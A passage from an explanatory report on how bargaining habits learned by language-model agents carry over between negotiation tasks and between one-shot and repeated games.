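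The results suggest that some bargaining habits carry over. After training only on second-hand sales, Hua and colleagues' model captured 49 percent of the gain in the marketplace task, up from 17 percent, and training on the marketplace improved its results in second-hand sales. Both tasks involve haggling over one price. But training on scheduling meetings lowered the score in second-hand sales from 0.32 to 0.17. The habits that Bergemann and colleagues' models learned by imitation also persisted against o3-mini, an opponent that was not used in their training.

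All of those negotiations were one-shot exchanges. Each lasted several turns but ended in at most one deal, and the same agents never met again. A buyer that learned to claim most of the gain in such deals has never had to deal again with a seller that remembers its earlier demands. If told that it will meet the same seller every week, it might adjust, as untrained models do in the prisoner's dilemma, or it might keep making the same demands and lose the seller.

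The agents from Advantage Alignment, by contrast, trained only with partners they would meet again. They normally cooperate in the first round and wait to see what the partner does. If they treated a single meeting like the first round of a longer game, they would cooperate with a stranger who could never repay them. That would be carry-over of the kind Peysakhovich and Rand describe in people, but this prediction is only a guess based on how the agents open their games. If a prompt said there was just one round, they might instead make the stingy offer that training with a lasting partner had taught them to avoid.
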